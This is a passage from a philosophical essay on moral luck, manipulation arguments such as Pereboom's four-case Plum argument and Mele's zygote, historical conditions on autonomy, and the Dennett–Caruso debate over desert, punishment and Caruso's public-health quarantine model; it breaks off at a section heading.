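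Hill therefore chooses someone with a more ordinary upbringing. Smith is walking to a shop when he finds an injured man alone, and he phones for an ambulance. He has direct control over whether he phones. He would have phoned in almost any similar situation, so his decision is not chancy. The empathy and moral sense that led him to phone are common, so having them is not lucky in Levy's sense either. Levy answers that if enough people would have done the same, Smith deserves no praise. Hill rightly rejects this. Smith's call may not have been heroic, but the injured man has good reason to be grateful for it, however many other people would have made it.

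The example shows an odd consequence of Levy's definition. If constitutive luck requires an unusual trait, his argument applies best to exceptionally good or bad people and least well to ordinary ones. Dennett could accept much of that. Levy could avoid the problem by counting every unchosen trait as lucky, however common, but then the sun's rising tomorrow would seem to be lucky too, since it matters to us and nobody controls it.

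Hill also denies that luck always removes responsibility. In one example, Ginny gives a large sum to charity after passing an advertisement that reminds her of people without clean water. In 30% of slightly different situations, she would keep her money, perhaps because she never notices the advertisement. Another donor would give in 95% of such situations. Hill thinks the steadier donor may deserve more praise, but he sees no reason why Ginny deserves none, since she gave for reasons she understood and cared about.

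Levy argues for the stronger conclusion. He holds that people are responsible for doing one thing only if they are responsible for doing it *rather than* something else, which they are not if luck explains the difference. Hill quotes a counterexample from the philosopher Garrett that makes this hard to believe. Someone facing a street full of people gives a dollar to one of them and has no idea why he chose that person. He still seems responsible for giving away the dollar.

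Constitutive luck is harder to dismiss. Hill's example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose extraordinary memory was obvious by the time he was five. Carlsen did nothing to earn it. But other grandmasters also have exceptional memories, and nobody is born a grandmaster, so Hill thinks Carlsen deserves some credit for what he did with his gift. Waller would say that Carlsen's capacity for hard work has a history too. A child whose efforts always failed or met with ridicule would not have developed the same persistence. And even if Carlsen does deserve credit for a brilliant move, it would take much more argument to show that Louise deserves to suffer for her silence.

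Some compatibilists reply to Levy that it does not matter how people came to be as they are. Levy answers that wrongdoers are often ignorant through no fault of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sixteenth-century surgeon who infects a patient because nobody yet knows about germs. The surgeon is surely not to blame. But as Hartman and Hill both point out, his ignorance excuses him whether or not he was also unlucky to be ignorant.

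### Luck and skill

Dennett's own answer to Levy and Caruso is that skill is not just more luck. He says that more than 99% of all living things have died childless, but none of anyone's ancestors did. That was astonishing luck, and it produced creatures who are "not just lucky but skilled". People are skilled at making the most of good luck and protecting themselves from bad luck, for example by staying off the roads when black ice is forecast. Dennett quotes Alex Bird, who made a fortune betting on horses and said that the harder he worked, the luckier he got.

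Caruso objects that people need luck to be capable of such work. Dennett replies that even someone with a feckless personality might have a devoted coach, or a brush with death that shocks him into changing. But these are also lucky events, so Dennett has shown only that there are many ways to be lucky enough, not that anyone can become skilled without luck.

Levy's definition of chancy luck supports a better defence of skill than Dennett's own. If a beginner shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run, he was lucky, because he would have missed if the ball had come an inch lower. A professional's home run also involves some luck, as Hill says, but it depends far more on his ability to read the pitch and time his swing. Becoming skilled largely means making success depend less on chance. The reformed brother had spent ten years making himself reliable. By thirty, he would have fetched his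 father even in the rain, with a headache, or without a reminder from his sister, so present luck had very little to do with it.

He was still lucky to become someone who would spend ten years on it. Levy can insist that this luck is enough to remove the man's responsibility, but then the objection is only that the man did not control where his abilities came from. That is close to the demand behind Strawson's regress, and Hill thinks calling it "luck" adds nothing. Hill also quotes Levy's admission that he cannot explain why luck should undermine responsibility.

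Thinking about luck can still change how people judge one another. The sister has been reliable since she was ten, and it may never have taken her much effort. She can know this and still reproach the brother who stayed at home, but she has less reason to congratulate herself on never having done the same.

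## Does it matter how the capacity was acquired?

The sister became reliable as a child by keeping small promises and finding that people counted on her. Suppose instead that a surgeon had secretly altered her brain one night when she was thirty, so that she cared about keeping her word. From the next morning, she would keep her promises as well as she does now, and for the same reasons. Some philosophers would say she was as responsible for her conduct as she is now, while others would say her conduct was really the surgeon's doing.

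Autonomy may depend only on the capacities a person has now, in which case growing up is just the way people happen to get it. Or it may also require that the person's capacities and values came about in the right way, which philosophers call a *historical condition*. Being a genuine banknote has such a condition, since even a perfect copy is a forgery if the central bank didn't print it. Dennett's remark that people grow into autonomy fits either view. None of his six conditions for a competent agent mentions a childhood, though one excludes anyone under another agent's control.

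### Professor Plum's four histories

Pereboom's best-known argument against compatibilism tests that condition. It concerns Professor Plum, who decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons. Caruso (2014) sets out the version from Pereboom's book of that year, in which Plum meets every condition that leading compatibilists have proposed. The murder isn't out of character, and his desire to commit it isn't irresistible. He wants to be moved by that desire, as Frankfurt requires. He responds to reasons, since he would have spared White if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also act on moral reasons, and usually does when his selfish ones are weak. Causes beyond his control determine his decision every time, but they differ from case to case:

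1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a kind of radio. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he would decide to kill White in exactly these circumstances.
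3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way, before he was old enough to prevent or change the training.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

In all four cases, the same thing happens in Plum's brain as he decides. In the first, the interference comes at the moment of decision, and in the second, it comes at the start of his life. In the third, ordinary training replaces the technology, and in the fourth nobody has arranged anything.

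Pereboom's argument has two premises, that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible in one but not the other. If both are true, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't responsible is that causes beyond his control determine his decision in every case. He thinks it can't matter whether the scientists did their work a few seconds or forty years before the murder.

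Pereboom has revised the first case. In his 2001 version, quoted by Mickelson (2017) in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, the scientists directly produced Plum's every state from moment to moment. Critics objected that such a creature might not be an agent at all. Pereboom therefore reduced the interference to a single push. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he compares it with everyday influences such as a disgusting smell or news that the home team has lost. In his example, 15 units of egoism are just enough to make Plum decide to kill White, and the scientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about a large pay rise, he would have needed 16 units and would not have killed White.

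This makes the case a fairer test, because Plum can now clearly respond to reasons. But the more the push resembles a bad mood, the less obvious it is that it excuses him, since nobody excuses a murderer for being in a bad mood.

### Control by another agent

Dennett refuses to say where in the series responsibility begins, for the same reason he won't look for the first mammal. He holds that freedom from another agent's control matters and comes in degrees. In the first case the scientists control Plum, in the third his teachers once had some control over him, and in the fourth nobody has any. So the first and last cases can differ a great deal even if neighbouring cases differ only a little.

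The second case is harder for Dennett to classify. He distinguishes a guided missile from a bullet, and the scientists in the first case have something like a missile because they can alter Plum's brain at any time. Those in the second case aim him like a bullet at the start of his life. They get no feedback and correct nothing afterward, so they seem to have caused the murder without controlling the murderer. But they don't need feedback, because they know in advance everything that will happen to him. They can still get whatever act they want from him, and *Elbow Room* defines control as that ability. Dennett developed his account for ordinary controllers, who have to watch what they are steering, and it gives no clear verdict on controllers who can foresee everything.

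Pereboom answers Dennett by replacing the scientists with a machine that came into existence by chance, and Mele has suggested using a force field instead. Suppose a stray force field passes through Plum's study and affects him exactly as the scientists' button did. Pereboom thinks Plum still isn't responsible, and he concludes that the scientists' intentions weren't what excused Plum in the original case.

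If the force field strikes just before Plum decides, many people will want to excuse him, as they might if he had taken the wrong pills by mistake. Dennett could agree, because he thinks it reasonable to ask whether something overwhelmed a person's self-control at the time. But Pereboom stipulates that the force field leaves Plum able to resist his desire and respond to reasons. If so, it has affected Plum little more than a disgusting smell might, and Dennett should hold him responsible.

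Suppose radiation alters Plum's genes when he is an embryo and leaves him a little more selfish. This is hardly a strange case, since radiation can alter genes. Anyone who would excuse Plum on this ground should also excuse everyone whose selfishness began with an unlucky set of genes. Pereboom would accept that, but he can't assume it in an argument meant to persuade people who don't. The case is still awkward for Dennett. If the accident wouldn't excuse Plum, it is hard to see why he should be excused when a scientist makes exactly the same change on purpose. His life would go the same way, and he could never tell which had happened.

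### The designed zygote

Mele's zygote argument asks almost exactly this question. A supremely intelligent being called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. From the laws of nature and the present state of the universe, she works out that a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms, in a woman called Mary, would grow into a man who would bring the event about. She puts the zygote together. The man, Ernie, grows up sane, well informed and ideally self-controlled. Thirty years later, he decides after rational deliberation that it is best to do what Diana wanted, and he does it. Mickelson gives Mele's argument, which runs roughly like this:

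1. Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for anything.
2. If determinism is true, people whose zygotes formed in the ordinary way are no freer or more responsible than Ernie, because the origin of his zygote makes no important difference.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody who grew from an ordinary human zygote is responsible for anything.

Because nobody interferes with Ernie after his conception, the second premise is more plausible than the matching steps in Pereboom's argument, and the first is less plausible. Suppose Diana wanted someone to save a particular girl from drowning, and Ernie jumps into the river. The girl's parents would thank him. If they later heard about Diana, they might want to thank her too, but they would have no obvious reason to take back their thanks to Ernie. If Ernie instead commits a murder, people may be more willing to excuse him because Diana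 is such a good candidate for the blame.

These arguments may also have little to do with determinism. Mele adapts Pereboom's second case by giving Plum's program a tiny chance, every few seconds, of incapacitating him. It never does, and he kills White as before. The program no longer guarantees the murder, but anyone who excused Plum before will surely excuse him now. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, imagines a Diana who can predict Ernie's act only with very high probability. Her success would trouble many libertarians as well as compatibilists, since most libertarians allow that a person's desires and values may strongly influence a free act. Mickelson and Levy conclude that constitutive luck is what deprives Plum and Ernie of freedom. If they are right, the stories about neuroscientists only illustrate a problem that Strawson and Levy can state without them.

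### A difference, or none

Compatibilists can answer either by finding a relevant difference between manipulated people and the rest of us or by accepting that manipulated people may be responsible. McKenna calls these the *soft-line* and *hard-line* replies.

Eddy Nahmias, an American compatibilist, distinguishes the cases by what would have happened if Plum had been kinder. In the fourth case he might have spared White, but in the first we expect the scientists would have turned up his egoism until he killed her. Nahmias and Oisín Deery later developed this idea into a theory of what it is to be the source of an act. Roughly, the source is the cause on which the act depends most reliably as circumstances vary. When someone manipulates Plum, that cause is the manipulator's plan. In an ordinary determined world it is Plum's own character and reasoning, because nothing in the remote past would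 have adjusted to produce the same result. Like the manipulated Plum, Ernie isn't the source of his act, since Diana would have chosen different atoms if she had foreseen that these would fail. The theory makes Dennett's contrast between causation and control more precise and deals better with a manipulator who never needs feedback.

Pereboom replies by supposing that the scientists' equipment can't produce more than 15 units, so they would have failed if Plum had been kinder. He allows that some readers may now hesitate to excuse Plum, but notes that the scientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the murder. But a correct calculation isn't enough to excuse anyone. In *Manipulation and Hard Compatibilism*, Coates (2007) describes a gangster who offers a desperate young man $2,500 to commit a murder, knowing that the sum will be enough. Most people would still blame the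 young man. If Plum has a better excuse, it is probably that the gangster offers a reason and leaves the young man to weigh it, while the scientists interfere with the weighing. That would distinguish the first case from bribery but not from the third case, because Plum's training also shaped how he weighs reasons.

McKenna defends the hard line by starting with the fourth case, before considering the neuroscientists. It isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility there, since whether determinism excuses people is the question at issue. If the four cases really are alike, it isn't clear in the first case either. Pereboom answers that someone undecided about determinism should stay open to new considerations, and the first case may be one. This is fair, but he also concedes that a compatibilist who thinks about that case and still holds Plum responsible isn't irrational. His argument links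 the verdicts on the four cases, but people still have to decide which verdict they trust most.

Frankfurt took the hard line further than most compatibilists would, and Kane called his position "a hard line indeed". In an example from Coates, a surgeon called Jones implants a chip that makes Smith want to kill anyone wearing a green shirt, want to be moved by that desire, and identify with it. Smith then kills everyone in an Irish pub on St Patrick's Day. Frankfurt saw no paradox in saying that a manipulator like Jones might create a "morally free agent", and that both of them might be fully responsible.

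Other compatibilists don't have to follow Frankfurt here. If nothing could have stopped Smith from killing someone in a green shirt, he was as unresponsive to reasons as Dennett's wasp, and that excuses him whatever his history. The hard line is much easier to accept for someone like Ernie, whose abilities are all intact.

Garnett combines the two replies. He thinks Ernie may well be a fair target for praise and blame, but lacks a valuable kind of freedom because Diana's will has governed his life to an extraordinary degree. This would explain why Ernie's story disturbs people even if he is responsible. It also helps distinguish the two versions of Plum's embryo. Plum is subjected to someone else's purposes when the scientist alters the embryo, but not when the stray force field does. That difference matters to how well Plum's life goes, even if he is equally to blame for White's death in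 both versions.

### Ann, Beth and the dean

Diana could not have ignored what Ernie wanted, because he did not exist yet. In another of Mele's examples, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the victim already has a settled way of life. Ann (a different Ann from the one who went to the beach) is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's values that compete with philosophy and install Ann's.

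Beth now has the same values as Ann and pursues them just as intelligently. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in her devotion to work and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers *bypassed* Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. If two people can be alike in every present respect and still differ in autonomy, then autonomy must depend partly on a person's history.

Dennett defends a competing view. He discusses the pair in *Freedom Evolves*, where he considers brainwashing alongside education. He is suspicious of examples in which someone simply puts beliefs and desires into another person's head. In *Natural Freedom*, he objects that Mele's thought experiments rely on a dubious appeal to mere logical or conceptual possibility.

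The details of Beth's case support his suspicion. If she keeps her memories, she remembers loving her free weekends but has no idea why she stopped, whereas Ann has no such gap in her understanding of herself. If the brainwashers also give Beth false memories of choosing to work harder, she is wrong about her own life in a way that Ann isn't. In both versions, the two women differ in their present states of mind as well as in their pasts. Dennett could therefore say that Beth is less autonomous because she is badly informed about herself.

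This answer is incomplete, because the dean might confess the next morning and hand over all his records. Beth would then be as well informed as Ann, but she would judge her old life by the values the brainwashers gave her, and would probably find it rather empty. Hearing the truth alone wouldn't restore her autonomy. She might get it back by taking a month off, seeing her old friends and finding out whether she missed her desk. If so, Beth needs the ability to question her new values and give them up. Whether she has that ability is a fact about her present condition, though her history is a strong reason to doubt it.

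Suppose Beth skips her mother's seventieth birthday to finish a paper. In the week after the brainwashing, her mother should blame the dean. Ten years later, that is much less clear. Pereboom is right that the passing of time alone changes nothing, but after ten years Beth would have had many more chances to reconsider than she had in the first week.

### Coming to see oneself as responsible

Fischer and Ravizza make history part of their theory through a process they call taking responsibility. As a child grows up, she comes to see that her choices affect what happens, and to accept that other people may fairly resent or thank her for what she does. Both beliefs must rest on evidence, such as what happens when she pushes her friend off a swing. By coming to see herself this way, she makes her ordinary way of deliberating her own. Fischer uses this requirement to separate Pereboom's first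 two cases. In the first, the button produces Plum's reasoning, so the reasoning isn't his own. In the second, Plum is programmed but has had a whole life in which to make his reasoning his own.

Pereboom argues that Plum owns his reasoning as much in the first case as anyone does after hearing bad news. He also points out that manipulators could cause someone to meet the requirement, and Fischer and Ravizza accept this. The requirement therefore rules out only manipulators who don't cause the person to meet it.

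The philosopher Michael Bratman doubts that responsibility requires a certain kind of history. Fischer and Ravizza, who think it does, had supported their view with examples of drunkenness. Two men may be equally unable to steer a car, one because he got drunk and the other because someone spiked his orange juice, and only the first is to blame for the crash. Bratman replies that this shows that history can make people responsible when they lack control now, but not that people who have control now also need the right history. He imagines that a neurosurgeon secretly gives him new desires that remain strongly responsive to reasons. He says that she deserves criticism but may still have produced a responsible agent.

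Fischer and Ravizza admit that the drunk driver doesn't settle the matter, but they think it would be odd if history mattered only when control was missing. That doesn't seem so odd, because the same is true of debts. If a man can't repay a loan, it matters whether he gambled the money away or a thief took it, but if he has the money, he can repay the loan however he got it.

Their theory also holds that adults are responsible only if they continue to see themselves as responsible. Mele tests this with Phil, a philosopher who becomes convinced, after much reflection, that determinism is true and nobody is really responsible. Phil still cares about other people and behaves much as he did before. Fischer and Ravizza say that Phil is not responsible, because he no longer sees himself as a fair target for resentment. They compare him with a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes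 passive about where his boat goes. But Phil, unlike the sailor, can still control what he does. If he left his father waiting at the hospital, his sister would hardly accept his opinions about determinism as an excuse. Their theory would also excuse Caruso and Pereboom from blame if they believe what they write about responsibility.

A child may well need to learn that other people will hold her to account, or she might never develop much self-control, so taking responsibility is a plausible stage in growing up. It is less plausible that adults who have acquired self-control lose their responsibility when they stop believing in it.

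### Adults created in an instant

We can test whether growing up is strictly necessary by considering an adult who never did. McKenna imagines two women, Suzie Normal and Suzie Instant. Suzie Normal grew up in the usual way. Suzie Instant came into existence a moment ago as an adult with the same character and abilities, and she seems to remember a childhood. Suppose that on her first afternoon Suzie Instant finds a purse with the owner's address in it. She keeps the money, even though she understands why she should return the purse, nobody is pressuring her, and she could easily resist the temptation.

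The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories *internalist* if they look only at an agent's internal features, and *externalist* if they also require the right kind of causal history. An internalist will say the two Suzies would be equally to blame. Mele's objection to brainwashing gives no reason to excuse Suzie Instant, because she had no earlier values for anyone to bypass. On Dennett's conditions, her false memories make her badly informed about her past, but they are irrelevant to whether she should return a purse.

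Pereboom would deny that anyone in these examples has basic desert, and McKenna's hard line is that manipulation alone doesn't show that any of them lacks it. Under the other two theories, the answers vary more between examples. Some entries below are implications of a theory that its defenders haven't stated themselves.

| Is this person responsible? | Dennett's conditions | Fischer and Ravizza |
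|---|---|---|
| Plum, after the button | No, because the scientists control him | No, because the reasoning isn't his own |
| Plum, after the force field | Yes, if he can still respond to reasons | No, for the same reason as with the button |
| Plum, programmed at the start of life | Unclear, because nobody steers him later | Yes |
| Plum, trained by his community | Yes, perhaps less than fully | Yes |
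| Plum, after a normal upbringing | Yes | Yes |
| Ernie | Unclear, as with the programmed Plum | Yes |
| Beth, in her first week | Less than Ann, because she is badly informed | No, because she hasn't made the new values her own |
| Suzie Instant | Yes | Not until she has taken responsibility |

Fischer and Ravizza's answer about Suzie Instant is hard to defend to the owner of the purse. Suzie knew what she was doing and could have done better, and the owner is unlikely to care that Suzie has existed for only six hours. If that is right, Dennett's remark is true of human beings, who can become autonomous only by growing up, but growing up is not part of what autonomy is. Growing up also lets other people see how someone behaves over many years, so they have good reason to trust Suzie Normal with a purse and very little to trust Suzie Instant.

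### Education and indoctrination

Real manipulators are more like the community that trained Plum than like Diana. Parents and teachers deliberately give children values that will guide them for life, without asking permission. The dean did the same to Beth. Anyone who thinks he took away her autonomy needs to explain why a good school doesn't take away its pupils' autonomy too.

Garnett answers that people lack autonomy to the extent that they are subject to *foreign wills*. One person subjects another to a foreign will by getting her to do something in a way that she would reject if she understood it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit isn't subject to a foreign will, because she welcomes the hypnotist's influence. How subject a person is depends on how strongly she would reject the influence, how much more likely it makes the act, and how precisely the other person has specified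 the act.

Garnett applies this to two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High gives its pupils beliefs that no new evidence can shake. Enlightened College teaches its pupils to treat what they learn as provisional and encourages them to criticise it. Teachers at both schools want their pupils to believe what is true. But at Indoctrination High this means believing a fixed list of doctrines, and the teachers can be almost certain that their pupils will still believe them at forty. The teachers at Enlightened College want their pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true, and can't predict what that will be. They have influenced their pupils a great deal but kept much less control over them.

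Garnett points out that unpredictability isn't valuable in itself. A teacher could also make her pupils unpredictable by putting devices in their brains that produced beliefs at random. The pupils would be fairly independent of her will but too irrational to live well.

Garnett's account fits Dennett's view that parents must gradually hand over control. It also suggests asking whether Plum's training in the third case left him able to question the selfishness it taught him. Pereboom says Plum can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, so it seems he could question it, much as the brother came to question his own laziness. Harsher training might have left him unable to see why White's life mattered, and then he would have a better excuse.

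Dennett would prefer philosophers to spend less time on neuroscientists and more on how friends, acquaintances and laws help or hinder people's decisions. A woman who grew up in a strict sect might refuse to speak to her brother because he left it. At eighteen she has hardly met anyone outside the sect, and her teachers have told her that doubt is a sin, so her brother has good reason to blame them more than her. If she then spends twenty years in a city among people who would gladly answer her questions, he can more fairly blame her for never asking any.

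## What kind of desert this responsibility supports

The woman from the strict sect may deserve her brother's reproach, but it doesn't follow that anyone may fine her or lock her up. Many people think the state may do both to a competent adult who commits a crime, because the offender deserves it. *Retributivism* is the view that wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to what they have done, even if their suffering does no good. Caruso rejects it because it relies on basic desert, which rests on the act alone.

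Dennett rejects it too, calling it "a hopeless muddle" in Dennett and Caruso. In Clark and colleagues he also asks for much shorter sentences, an end to most imprisonment and better protection of prisoners' rights, all of which Waller would welcome. But Dennett thinks people can still deserve penalties under rules that have good results and that people would agree to live by. The sceptics doubt that this is desert at all, or that it could justify making anyone suffer.

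### Red cards and contracts

A footballer who breaks an opponent's leg deserves a red card, and Dennett told Tufts Now that nobody gets out of one by describing a hard childhood. The referee considers only the foul, not whether sending this player off will improve football. The people who write the rules keep the red card because the game would be worse without it. Pereboom explains Dennett's view along these lines in his foreword to Dennett and Caruso. Judges can look back at the crime when they sentence someone, but the safety that the whole system provides justifies having judges and sentences.

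Suppose a builder signs a contract to finish a roof by October and to pay £5,000 if she is late. She finishes late and refuses to pay. Her client sues, she ignores the court, and the state eventually takes the money by force or sends her to prison. In his review of Waller, Dennett argues that anyone who signs a contract tacitly joins a system that enforces contracts in these ways. He calls this "a wonderful bargain", because contracts are carefully worded promises and he doesn't want to live in a world where nobody can rely on a promise.

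Dennett thinks competent adults have all made a bargain of this kind. They know others will hold them to account, and tacitly accept this in return for political freedom. He pictures them as members of a Moral Agents Club, which admits people who meet his six conditions, including being punishable. Members deserve good things as well as penalties. In his 2017 reply, Dennett says they deserve to have others honour their contracts, and to move about freely unless they become dangerous.

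This kind of desert lasts only as long as the society does. Kant held that a community about to break up should first execute the last murderer in its prison. Dennett doubts that many people still agree, though he understands the urge. In Clark and colleagues, he imagines a film in which the villain escapes to a private island stocked with every pleasure. Audiences would much prefer an ending in which a great white shark eats him. Dennett thinks institutions have brought this desire under control and put it to use, but that nobody has a duty to satisfy it.

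Clark, a sceptic like Waller, thinks Dennett should therefore stop talking about "just deserts", since the phrase suggests that an offender's suffering is good in itself. Dennett answers that punishment is as necessary to civilisation as food and water are to life. That may be a reason to keep punishment, but it isn't a reason to call it deserved. A better reason to call it deserved is that people say the footballer deserved his red card without supposing that his misery is good.

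More seriously, Pereboom suspects that a penalty justified only by its good consequences is really an incentive, like a discount for paying early, and that nobody deserves it. But if a referee sent off a player who had done nothing, to frighten the others into behaving, that would be an incentive too, and everyone would say the player didn't deserve it. Desert under rules therefore differs from incentives alone because it limits who may be penalised and for what. This limit does not show that it is fair to subject people to the rules in the first place.

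### Taking charge of one's life

Waller accepts that competent adults should run their own lives, and he thinks it is good for them to have this *take-charge responsibility*. A woman of twenty-five who manages her own money would hate to have her father pay her bills. If she overspends, the mistake is hers, and she will probably want to sort it out herself. But none of this shows that she deserves to suffer for it. Waller therefore thinks that Dennett has confused being fit to take charge with being blameworthy. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Waller argues that the benefits of take-charge responsibility are no evidence that blaming people is legitimate.

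Dennett replies that he wants to replace the absolute kind of moral responsibility that Waller rejects with take-charge responsibility for the role of a competent citizen in a free society. He denies confusing the two. Since Waller thinks take-charge responsibility is real and valuable, Dennett can't see what Waller still objects to.

This reply is too quick, because Waller approves of letting people take charge but has not agreed that anyone may punish them for doing it badly. Dennett's citizen is liable to punishment, which is the point in dispute. The contract supplies the missing justification for punishment. If the woman overspends her own money, she mainly hurts herself, but if she borrows her sister's savings and spends them on clothes, she has let down someone who relied on her. Her sister would never have lent her the money without being able to hold her to the promise. So competence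 alone does not make someone deserve a penalty. Dennett also needs people to have accepted the arrangement, or at least to have good reason to accept it.

### A game that nobody can refuse

Waller also objects that nobody has really accepted Dennett's bargain. He calls it coercive because only a hermit could refuse it, and everyone else would regard the hermit as demented, fit for treatment and unworthy of respect. Given that alternative, he is not surprised that even people the system treats very badly ask to remain in it. He adds that agreeing to a game doesn't make it fair. If one tennis player has to wear combat boots weighing ten pounds each and her opponent wears tennis shoes, the match is unfair even if she agreed to play.

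Dennett grants the point about the boots. But he thinks a game that almost everybody agrees to play, such as baseball with its home-run rule, will probably be about as fair as a game can be. He invites anyone who dislikes the present arrangement to design a better game and see who joins.

The comparison with baseball fails here because players who dislike a rule can threaten to leave, which gives the others a reason to listen. People can seldom make that threat to the society they were born into, and the most disadvantaged often have the least say over its rules. Widespread participation in a society is therefore weak evidence that its rules are fair.

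But Dennett doesn't need everyone to have consented. No one asks drivers in Britain whether they agree to keep left, and a driver who ignores the rule can't excuse himself by saying he never agreed to it. The rule binds him because every driver, including him, has good reason to want it. Punishment could bind people in the same way, but it is much harder to justify, because keeping left burdens all drivers about equally, whereas a prison sentence burdens one person. Dennett would have to show that even people who do badly under the rules have reason to prefer them to the alternatives.

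Waller admitted that he had no complete alternative, but he pointed to air traffic control and medicine, where people report their mistakes more honestly if nobody blames them. Dennett thinks this works only because punishment remains available. A hospital can promise not to blame a doctor who reports giving the wrong dose, but it also needs a way to deal with one who forges the records. Waller concedes that restorative justice, in which offenders acknowledge the wrong and the community tries to take them back, for now also depends on punishment being available.

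### Quarantine instead of punishment

Caruso has worked out an alternative in much more detail. It begins with an analogy of Pereboom's, which Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets out roughly like this:

1. Criminals do not have basic desert, so they do not deserve to suffer just for what they did.
2. People who carry a dangerous disease are usually not responsible for having caught it.
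3. It can still be right to quarantine them, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For the same reason, it can be right to detain a dangerous criminal who doesn't deserve it.

Because this argument appeals to self-defence and not to the best overall results, it limits what the state may do. Caruso holds that the state must use the least restrictive measure that will keep people safe. We don't quarantine people with colds, and some minor offenders would need only monitoring. Ruth, the accountant who stole from a housing charity, might never go to prison, since keeping her away from other people's money could be enough. The state would also have to try to rehabilitate the people it detained, just as doctors try to cure patients in quarantine. If someone could never be safely released, the state would not be justified in making his life more unpleasant than safety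 required.

Quarantine is also a last resort in public health, and a good health service tries to prevent outbreaks. Caruso likewise wants the state to focus on the causes of crime, such as poverty, abuse, homelessness, untreated mental illness and bad schools. He considers reducing these injustices one of the main purposes of criminal justice.

Caruso (2023), in *Rejecting Retributivism*, adds an argument for readers who are unsure whether basic desert exists. Anyone who deliberately inflicts serious harm needs a justification that meets a high standard of proof, and Caruso thinks every defence of basic desert faces objections too serious for it to meet that standard. Dennett doesn't rely on basic desert, so the argument as it stands doesn't apply to him. But he too wants the state to harm people deliberately, and he bears a similar burden of proof when he says that civilisation couldn't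 survive without such harm.

A sceptic can accept some punishment, though Caruso's model includes none. Pereboom allows fines, and probably short prison terms, to deter others from crime, as long as the offender can still live reasonably well. Harsher penalties would use one person merely as a means to everyone else's safety.

### Would quarantine work?

Dennett doubts that anyone could enforce a quarantine without punishing people who break it. He told Tufts Now that a law with no punishment is "just a suggestion". Caruso answers that enforcement requires only better security. Boudry illustrates this with a tiger that escapes from a zoo. The keepers build a higher fence rather than punish the tiger. If a man with an infectious disease keeps leaving his hotel room, the authorities can lock the door, and if he coughs on the staff, they can pass his meals through a hatch.

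This shows that quarantine without punishment is possible, though the man in the room may not notice the difference. Dennett thinks there is often no difference between quarantine and punishment. He asks what Waller would do with Bernie Madoff, the financier whose fraud cost investors billions. Presumably the authorities would take his fortune and ban him from finance. They would not do this to someone who lost as much through an unavoidable mistake, so Dennett concludes that they would be punishing Madoff for his guilt. Caruso has a reasonable answer to most of this, which is that Madoff, unlike the person who made the mistake, is likely to cheat again, and that taking back stolen money returns it to its owners.

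Caruso has a harder time saying when detention should end. A burglar with a three-year sentence can go home after three years, whatever a psychologist concludes about him. Under quarantine, he would have to persuade someone that he was safe. In Clark and colleagues, Dennett notes that an offender who escaped blame by saying "I could not have done otherwise" would then have to insist that he could do otherwise in future. Judging his future conduct may be as hard as judging what he deserved. Dennett thinks few people would choose detention with no fixed end over a fixed punishment followed by the return of their rights.

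Caruso replies that the danger a person poses limits what the state may do to him, so no sanction can be out of proportion to that danger. But under this limit, the burglar still would not know when he will get out. Caruso also argues that belief in desert has been a poor safeguard in practice. He reports that the United States imprisoned more than 700 people per 100,000, while Norway, Sweden and Finland imprisoned about 70. In a 2014 survey, 57% of Americans rejected the idea that forces outside our control determine success in life, compared with 31% of Germans. These figures show that a country where belief in desert is strong can still imprison people on an enormous scale. They do not show that the belief causes high imprisonment, because the survey did not include the three Nordic countries and these societies differ in many other ways.

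Dennett also imagines a pill that removes all criminal tendencies and has no side effects. As Boudry reports, Caruso accepts that a murderer who took it could go home the same day. Dennett thinks that nobody would respect a law that allowed this, and that it wouldn't deserve respect, because anyone could commit one murder and only have to take a pill. Caruso can reply that a society with such a pill might give it to people before they killed anyone, but this raises the problem of how the state may treat people who have done nothing wrong.

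Caruso says the state may detain people only after they have committed a crime, because an innocent person is not a danger to society. Boudry tests this with two cases. Walter, who has always been peaceful, finds his wife with her lover, kills the lover in a rage and immediately feels remorse. Donald is a sadistic psychopath who has never killed anyone but is waiting for his chance. If protection is the only reason to detain anybody, the state should lock up Donald and perhaps let Walter go. Boudry suspects that Caruso avoids this result by relying on a notion of desert.

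Caruso can also protect Donald by pointing out that officials are bad at predicting who will kill, and that a government with the power to detain people for what they might do would probably abuse it. This is a strong reason for caution now, but it would weaken if predictions became very accurate, and it provides no reason to detain Walter. Dennett can explain both cases simply, because Walter broke a rule he was able to keep and Donald hasn't broken one yet.

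### Scepticism under another name?

Caruso argues that Dennett's position must reduce to either scepticism or retributivism. Sceptics can already defend sanctions by their good effects, so if Dennett does no more than that, he differs from them only in using the word "desert". If he insists that offenders deserve harm for what they did, he has accepted retribution and merely justified it by its effects.

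Walter's case shows why Dennett isn't simply a sceptic. Dennett's rules allow the state to punish Walter even though he will never hurt anyone again, while Caruso's model does not. The charge that Dennett's view is disguised retribution is closer to the truth, since a judge applying his rules would look back at the crime much as a retributivist would. But Dennett would have to give up those rules if gentler ones protected people equally well, whereas a retributivist would not, because he thinks the guilty should suffer in any case.

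Dennett has the stronger case in the dispute over what "desert" means. If responsibility is a human institution like money, it makes little sense to ask whether Walter *truly* deserves prison, apart from all human rules. But people can change their institutions, which favors Caruso. Once Dennett justifies punishment by its results, he has to accept whatever system has the best results, and that might be quarantine. He can't settle the question by showing that blame is useful in a society that already depends on it.

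### When society breaks the bargain

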